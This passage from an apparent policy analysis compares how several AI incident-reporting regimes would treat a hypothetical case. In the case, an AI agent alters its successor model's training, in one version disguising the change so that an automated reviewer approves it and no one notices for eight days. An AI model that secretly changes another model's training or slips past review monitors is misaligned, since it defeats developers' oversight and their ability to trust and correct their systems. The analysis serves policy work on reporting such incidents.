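| Rule | The agent disclosed the change | The agent disguised the change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Possibly a report to OES by 24 March |
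| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Arnold and Llerena | Probably a short notice, then a fuller report | A report, perhaps sooner |
| OpenAI's request | No report | No report |

Deception is the only ground on which SB 53 might require a report here, because nobody was killed or injured and the loss was 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold for property damage. In the first version, the agent used no deceptive technique, so the company would not have to report. In the second, the agent subverted one of the developer's controls during ordinary work, and the two sides would dispute whether this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company could say that a spoiled training run is far from a catastrophe. An official could answer that a model that would secretly alter its successor's training might also weaken its successor's safeguards.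 The official seems to have the better argument, but the company would decide first whether to file.

If the EU Act covers the model, which the engineer in Dublin makes more likely, the only listed harm that might fit is serious harm to property. The definition does not expressly exclude the developer's own property, and $3 million is a large sum. But the machines still work, and the company's loss of money and time is not obviously harm to property. If the AI Office decided that it was serious harm to property, a company that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report, so its report would also be due on 24 March. Disguising the change would not alter this result, because the EU definition depends on harm. If the agent had also broken into an account to make the change, the company might have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach by 14 March.

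Arnold and Llerena's test would probably require a report in both versions, because the company did not expect the change, its automated reviewer failed to stop it, and nobody noticed for eight days. The notice could be brief and confidential. In the fuller report, the company would explain why the reviewer approved the change, whether the agent had done anything similar before, and whether staff were still using it. The disguised change would deserve faster attention because other hidden changes might still be in the code.

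OpenAI's definition would not cover either version, even if the loss had been $300 million, because the agent did not threaten an outsider's security or confidential information. The proposed monitoring duty might have helped the company find the change sooner, but it would not have required the company to tell the state.

These results differ because the rules treat the developer's own losses and its safety failures differently. The $3 million is a poor measure of what officials could learn from the case. If the colleague had found the change after one hour, the company would have lost about $15,600 at the same rate of spending, although the agent would have done the same thing. A lower financial threshold would cover the eight-day version but not the one-hour one. Arnold and Llerena's test could still cover the one-hour version, because the agent's action would have been just as unexpected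 and the automated reviewer would still have approved it.
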